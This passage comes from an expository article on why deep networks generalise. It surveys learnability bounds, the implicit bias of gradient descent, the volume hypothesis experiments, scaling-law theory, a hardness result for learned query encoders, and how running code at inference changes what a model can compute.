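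Explicit regularisation does not explain why these networks generalise either. The Inception network reached 85.75% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 without random cropping of the images or a penalty on large weights, compared with 89.05% with both. On ImageNet, removing all explicit regularisation lowered accuracy substantially, from 77.84% to 59.80%, but this was still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

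### Nearly every architecture is learnable

One might hope that theory could at least separate good architectures from bad ones by asking which are PAC learnable. In May 2026, Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure*, proved that practically all of them are. Their theorem covers fully connected and convolutional networks, graph networks, and transformers with a fixed input length. The size and wiring of the network are fixed, but the weights can be arbitrarily large. With error ε and failure probability δ, the training error is close to the true error for all weight settings at once after

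C (K + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

examples, where C is a universal constant and K is a finite number that depends on the architecture.

The proof assumes only that the network's operations are o-minimal, meaning that any set of real numbers they can define consists of finitely many points and intervals. ReLUs, sigmoids, attention and the usual normalisation layers all qualify. Sine on the whole real line does not, because it is zero at infinitely many separate points. This exclusion matters because the rule "answer 1 if sin(wx) is positive" has infinite VC dimension despite having only one weight, w. A fixed network built from o-minimal operations can produce every possible labelling only for sets of inputs up to some finite size.

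Kratsios and colleagues conclude that finite sample complexity is too coarse a criterion for comparing architectures. For example, the Inception and fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 have about the same number of weights and both have finite sample complexity, but their test accuracies differ by 33 points.

Sharper bounds on a model's capacity don't help much to explain how real models generalise. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves that the VC dimension of a transformer with W weights, L layers and inputs of length T is at most on the order of L · W · log(TW), and that some transformers nearly reach this. The result is for transformers that attend only to the best-matching positions, unlike the usual kind. With a million weights, ten layers and inputs of 1,000 tokens, the formula gives about 200 million before constants. A learner that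 must handle every data source may need that many examples. When a model performs well with fewer, the explanation has to involve the training algorithm, the typical behaviour of networks that fit the data, or the data themselves.

### Does gradient descent prefer simple solutions?

When many weight settings fit the data, gradient descent may favour some of them without any explicit penalty. Theorists call this its implicit bias. It is easiest to see in a linear model with two inputs and one training example, x = (3, 4) with label 25. The weights (3, 4) fit the example, because 9 + 16 = 25, and so do (−1, 7) and infinitely many others. Every gradient step adds a multiple of x to the weights, so gradient descent from zero can reach only multiples of (3, 4). It ends at (3, 4), the shortest weight vector that fits. With more examples, the weights stay within the span of the training inputs,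 and gradient descent again ends at the shortest solution.

This bias can be strong enough to make regularisation unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues used a kernel method to find the shortest solution that exactly fits the training data in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Its test error was 1.2%, and adding a penalty on the weights did not improve it. But a solution's length is a poor guide to how well it predicts. When they preprocessed the images with wavelets, the error halved to 0.6%, although the solution's length grew from 220 to 390.

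For classification, the corresponding result is that SGD on linearly separable data converges to the linear classifier with the largest margin. The margin is the distance between the boundary separating the categories and the nearest training inputs. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) cites a proof of this result and also reports experiments on small neural networks, in which SGD reached larger margins than a random choice among networks that fit the training data.

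Implicit bias cannot fully explain generalisation, because gradient descent has the same bias when it trains on random labels, and the fit it finds there is useless on new images. A bias towards short or large-margin solutions helps only if the true rule is close to one of them.

### Are most fitting networks already good?

Chiang, Ni and colleagues proposed in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* that networks can generalise without a special bias from gradient descent. Their volume hypothesis is that, among weight settings that fit the training data, those that predict well on new data occupy far more of the weight space than those that predict badly. If so, almost any method that fits the training data would find weights that predict well.

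Chiang and colleagues compared networks trained by SGD with networks found by guess and check, which draws all the weights at random and repeats until a network classifies every training example correctly. The network had more than 10,000 weights and had to tell apart two categories of images after seeing 2 to 32 examples. Such a network can fit the training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. But they found that the randomly chosen networks performed about as well as SGD-trained networks with a similar training loss, after adjusting the loss for the size of the weights. Guess and check does not scale to larger training sets, because a random yes-or-no function fits even 32 labels only about once in 4.3 billion tries.

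Peleg and Hein traced the tie between SGD and guess and check to a poor starting point for SGD. Chiang and colleagues drew the starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1, which makes the network's outputs large. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, the loss is nearly zero, so the gradients vanish and SGD stops with a decision boundary close to the images. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD from these weights reached 83.6% accuracy on average, and guess and check reached 82.8%. With a standard, smaller starting scale, SGD reached 96.3%. The scale makes no difference to guess and check, since multiplying a ReLU layer by a positive constant doesn't change which category scores highest.

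They also varied the networks' width and depth. Wider networks did better with SGD, but width had little effect on the random networks, which suggests that the improvement comes from the training algorithm. Deeper networks did worse with both methods, so that decline probably comes from the architecture.

The comparison changes with more data. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. Guess and check would take far too long with hundreds of examples, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics. It takes a random walk through the weight settings and continually estimates how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. The walk avoids combinations it has visited often, so it also reaches very rare ones. Some runs took more than 600 hours.

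The table compares the test accuracy, in percent, of the most common kind of network that fits all the training data with that of full-batch gradient descent. The results are for the smallest network tested, on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images.

| Training examples | MNIST: random fit | MNIST: gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST: random fit | Fashion-MNIST: gradient descent |
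|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

Pakman and colleagues emphasise that the accuracy gap between gradient descent and the random fit shrinks with more data, from 30 points to 13.5 on MNIST. They conclude that the bias of gradient descent matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. The error rates support this less clearly, because on MNIST the random fit makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600, although on Fashion-MNIST the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. Pakman and colleagues also cite a molecular-dynamics study with larger training sets, in which typical fitting networks often matched or beat SGD.

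A theorem explains why random fits can be good at all. Suppose a random network computes the target with probability p. Guess and check then needs about 1/p tries, so it behaves like a learner that chooses from only 1/p functions, and the counting argument for finite classes gives a sample size of about ln(1/p)/ε. The question is how small p is. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a target that a small ReLU network with d layers of w units can compute, and draw a network with D layers of W units at random from all those that fit the data. To contain a copy of the small network, the large one needs w suitable units in each layer. Each has about W incoming weights, which makes w · W · D weights that must lie in narrow ranges. All the others can take any value. In a deeper small network errors can build up from layer to layer, so the ranges must be narrower, which adds a factor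 of d. The error is therefore at most about

w · d · W · D / n

after n examples, ignoring logarithms and constants. If W = 1,000 and D = 10, the large network has about 10 million weights. If the small network has three layers of ten units, the numerator is 300,000, while the VC dimension of the large network is about 100 million.

Madhow and Wang extended the result to data with some wrong labels, which the random network must fit too. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, their bound on the error is about that share times the number of units per layer. With 1,000 units per layer, the bound is informative only if fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong, whereas the CIFAR-10 networks tolerated far more. The volume hypothesis also cannot hold for every learning problem, since Burla and Livni constructed a convex problem in which every model that nearly minimises the training loss predicts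 badly.

### Structure that gradient descent can climb

Parities show that gradient descent can fail to learn a simple target even when good solutions are plentiful. A small ReLU network can compute any parity on n bits, so by Madhow and Wang's theorem, a network chosen at random from those that fit the data would learn parities from a number of examples polynomial in n. Ordinary gradient descent, as described earlier, soon fails as n grows, so it does not behave like this random choice. Choosing a network at random in this way would take far too long to carry out.

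This points to the third explanation, that real data give partial credit. In a staircase target, each feature the network finds makes the next one detectable. If photographs and text are like this, gradient descent can find useful features one at a time from averages over the examples. Medvedev and colleagues similarly argue that the success of deep learning depends on real problems not being worst cases. They note that deep models can be learned from about as many examples as they have parameters, but are hard to train in the worst case. They add that much current progress comes from finding better training data, not better training algorithms.

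The random-label experiment fits this explanation, since changing only the labels removed the ability to generalise. The difference between architectures also fits. Convolutional networks, which look for the same local patterns everywhere in an image, beat the fully connected network by 24 to 33 points on the true labels. But this evidence is indirect, because nobody has a formula for the target on photographs, so a theorist can't calculate which features carry partial credit as they can for a synthetic target.

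The three explanations are compatible. The data determine whether there is a path to a good solution, and the architecture determines which features are easy to represent. Gradient descent then selects one of the many solutions that fit.

### Predicting the shape of training curves

The step-by-step account makes predictions about training that experiments can check. One is that a network learns features in a definite order, and that each causes a sudden drop in the loss. Suppose the weight for feature k starts at a small size s and grows exponentially at rate r_k. It reaches size 1 at time

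t_k = ln(1/s) / r_k,

and has little effect until shortly before then. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) derives this formula for a simplified family of models. Smaller starting weights increase the time between one drop and the next, so the steps become more distinct. Barak and colleagues' experiments on parities, described earlier, found the same kind of hidden growth in ordinary networks.

Large models seem to contradict this, because their loss usually falls smoothly. It follows a scaling law, which means that it decreases as a power of the amount of data or computation. Many small steps can add up to such a curve. Suppose feature k grows at rate 1/k, learning it lowers the loss by 1/k², and ln(1/s) is 10. The network then learns feature k at time 10k. At time 100 it has learned ten features and the remaining loss is 0.095. At time 1,000 it has learned 100 features and the remaining loss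 is 0.010, so ten times as much training divides the loss by about ten. In general, if the growth rates fall as k^(−p) and the contributions to the loss as k^(−q), with q above 1, the loss falls as

t^(−(q−1)/p).

*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) applies this idea to SGD on a sum of many single-index targets. SGD learns each target abruptly after a long search, but with enough targets of different strengths, the total loss follows a smooth power law. *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (2026) derives the order of learning, the plateaus and the scaling law from a single mechanism in a two-layer network.

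Measurements on synthetic data agree with formulas of this type. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) trained a toy model with 1,024 features and 1,024 dimensions to represent them. Its theory predicts that the loss falls as a power law with exponent (a + 2b − 1)/a, where a describes how quickly the strength of the input features declines and b how quickly their importance does. This is the general formula above with p = a and q = a + 2b. For a = 2 and b = 1, the exponent is 1.5. The fitted exponents matched the formula across the values tested. The formula no longer holds when the model has to represent more features than it has dimensions, as researchers believe language models do.

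These theories have not yet passed a hard test on large models. They assume that feature strengths follow a power law, so predicting a language model's loss would first require measuring those strengths independently. A smooth power law in the loss is also weak evidence for any one mechanism, because researchers have derived scaling laws for kernel methods and linear regression too, where the features never change, according to *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026). That paper and two related ones find the same exponent for the best possible learner under different activations and widths, but this result bounds what any learner could achieve with the data and does not describe SGD. The order of learning and the timing of the steps are better tests because they are more specific predictions.

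### A search component that fails to generalise

Hardness results can also suggest where real systems will have trouble. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) studies a common design for search systems. One network turns each document into a vector in advance. Another, the query encoder, turns a question into a vector, and the system returns the documents whose vectors have the largest inner products with the question's vector.

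Wikum and colleagues first tested how well any query vector could do with the documents fixed. For each question, they directly computed a vector to rank the right documents above the others. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these vectors recovered at least 95% of the right documents. For new questions, trained query encoders rarely recovered more than 50% and often recovered less than 25%.

The encoders easily fit their training questions. The table shows the average share of the correct documents that they retrieved after further training on each benchmark.

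| Benchmark and model | Training questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| BRIGHT (complex questions), DistilBERT | 95.7% | 14.8% |
| BRIGHT, Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 98.2% | 24.5% |
| LIMIT (synthetic), Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 100% | 6.8% |
| LIMIT, GTE-ModernColBERT | 100% | 99.8% |

They built a search task out of parities to show that such failures can have a computational cause. Each question is a random set of keywords from a list of P, and each document has a binary code. Each bit of the correct document's code is the parity of the number of the question's keywords that fall in a hidden subset of the list. A small ReLU network can compute the ideal query vector, but a statistical query learner needs exponentially many queries to do noticeably better than returning random documents. With 300 keywords, 1,024 documents and a tolerance of 0.01, their lower bound is about 6 × 10^19 queries for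 a learner that succeeds half the time. Gaussian elimination recovers the hidden subsets from 600 individual examples.

The theorem proves that this kind of hardness is possible, but the measurements don't show that it caused the failures. On LIMIT it almost certainly did not. GTE-ModernColBERT, which stores several vectors per text and matches them individually, learned the same task almost perfectly by gradient descent. A target hard for statistical queries would be hard for both architectures under the usual training conditions. The single-vector model probably failed because its architecture doesn't favour matching individual words. Wikum and colleagues call their hard task contrived and say that the gap on real benchmarks depends partly on their training setup.

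### What a model can compute at run time

All these bounds concern what a network can learn in its weights from labelled examples, and they assume the trained network answers in one pass. A language model can also write out intermediate steps before it answers, or write and run a program, and this changes which problems it can solve.

Suppose a user gives such a model 60 correctly labelled examples of a 50-bit parity. If the model writes and runs a program for Gaussian elimination, it almost certainly finds the hidden subset. The statistical query bound does not apply, because the program works with individual examples. The weights need to encode only how to write the program, not the hidden subset, so the same weights work for all 2^50 parities. Training the network on the same 60 examples with ordinary gradient descent would leave it guessing on new inputs.

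The model must still have learned the procedure somewhere. Text that explains algorithms or works through solutions gives a learner much more than input–label pairs do, as the results on intermediate steps showed. Yang and colleagues calculated how many worked solutions a transformer needs. For inputs of length T and solutions of T′ steps, a learner that picks any transformer consistent with every step needs at most on the order of

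L · W · log((T + T′)W) / ε

examples. For a million weights, increasing the total length from 1,000 to a million tokens raises this by only a third. The result does not say how to find such a transformer, since it counts examples and ignores computing time. The theorem of Kratsios and colleagues covers a model that writes out steps only up to a number of steps fixed in advance.

A model that runs code avoids only the limits that come from gradient descent. Its program still needs at least 50 examples to identify an arbitrary 50-bit parity, and wrong labels still make long parities hard. Because the model may have used code or written steps to solve a parity problem, a correct answer is poor evidence about what training put into the weights, unless the test makes the model answer at once, without written steps or tools.
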